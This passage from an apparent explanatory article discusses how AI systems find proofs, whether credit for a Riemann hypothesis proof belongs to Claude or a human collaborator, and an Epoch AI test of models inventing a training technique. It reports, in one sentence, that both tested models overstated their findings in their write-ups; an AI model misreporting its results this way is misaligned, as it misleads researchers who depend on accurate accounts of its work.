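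A checker can't identify which valid steps lead toward a proof, though. From x = 2 one can validly infer that x + 1 = 3, x + 2 = 4, and endlessly many other useless truths. Suppose a proof has 100 turning points with ten reasonable options at each. Choosing at random would take around 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is enough for perhaps 10,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each. So few attempts can succeed only if the model's suggestions are already very good. They might come from heuristics about what tends to work, as a human mathematician's often do, but the proof alone doesn't show whether they did.

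For the Riemann hypothesis, it is also unclear how much of the direction came from Claude and how much from Alpöge. The Lean community wrote of "new ideas in this proof", but the verification shows that the ideas work without showing who came up with them.

### Failing to invent a training method

Models did much worse when Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked them for a new idea in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings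 in their write-ups.

Slow, noisy feedback is probably a more important cause than lack of knowledge, since models are trained on a great deal of text about machine learning. Lean can reject a bad step in a proof almost at once, and a game responds to every move, but a training experiment takes hours or days of computing and gives a noisy result. A system that depends on many quick corrections can therefore make few of them. This would support the Foundation's view that exact checking is essential to what reasoning models do well.

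The comparison is harsh, though, because Epoch chose a human idea that had succeeded, and most ideas researchers try fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The test covered a single technique, and both models now have successors. The result is good evidence that success in mathematics does not automatically extend to inventing methods elsewhere, but it does little to show that the limit is permanent.

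### What the scores leave open

None of these results refutes Chollet's narrower claim about models that answer in a single pass. Astra scored 96.7% on the games even with its reasoning setting at "none", but it made many moves in sequence with a record of earlier ones, so it was not answering in a single pass. The results are for whole systems, in which written steps, memory, tools and sometimes a person all contribute. Frieder's main conclusion is that no single component explains the competition entries' performance.

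Outsiders can't separate these contributions in the strongest systems because they have no access to the parameters and often can't see the reasoning either. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Without the parameters, researchers can't patch activity inside Astra to test whether its shorthand for a mechanism works like the abstract labels that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. They also can't test whether the model that proved a theorem represents the roles in an argument independently of their content. Frieder's system may be a more promising subject because it runs on an open model and does well on the same games. Researchers could change a rule in its internal activity, leave its files unchanged, and check whether its next moves follow the new rule.
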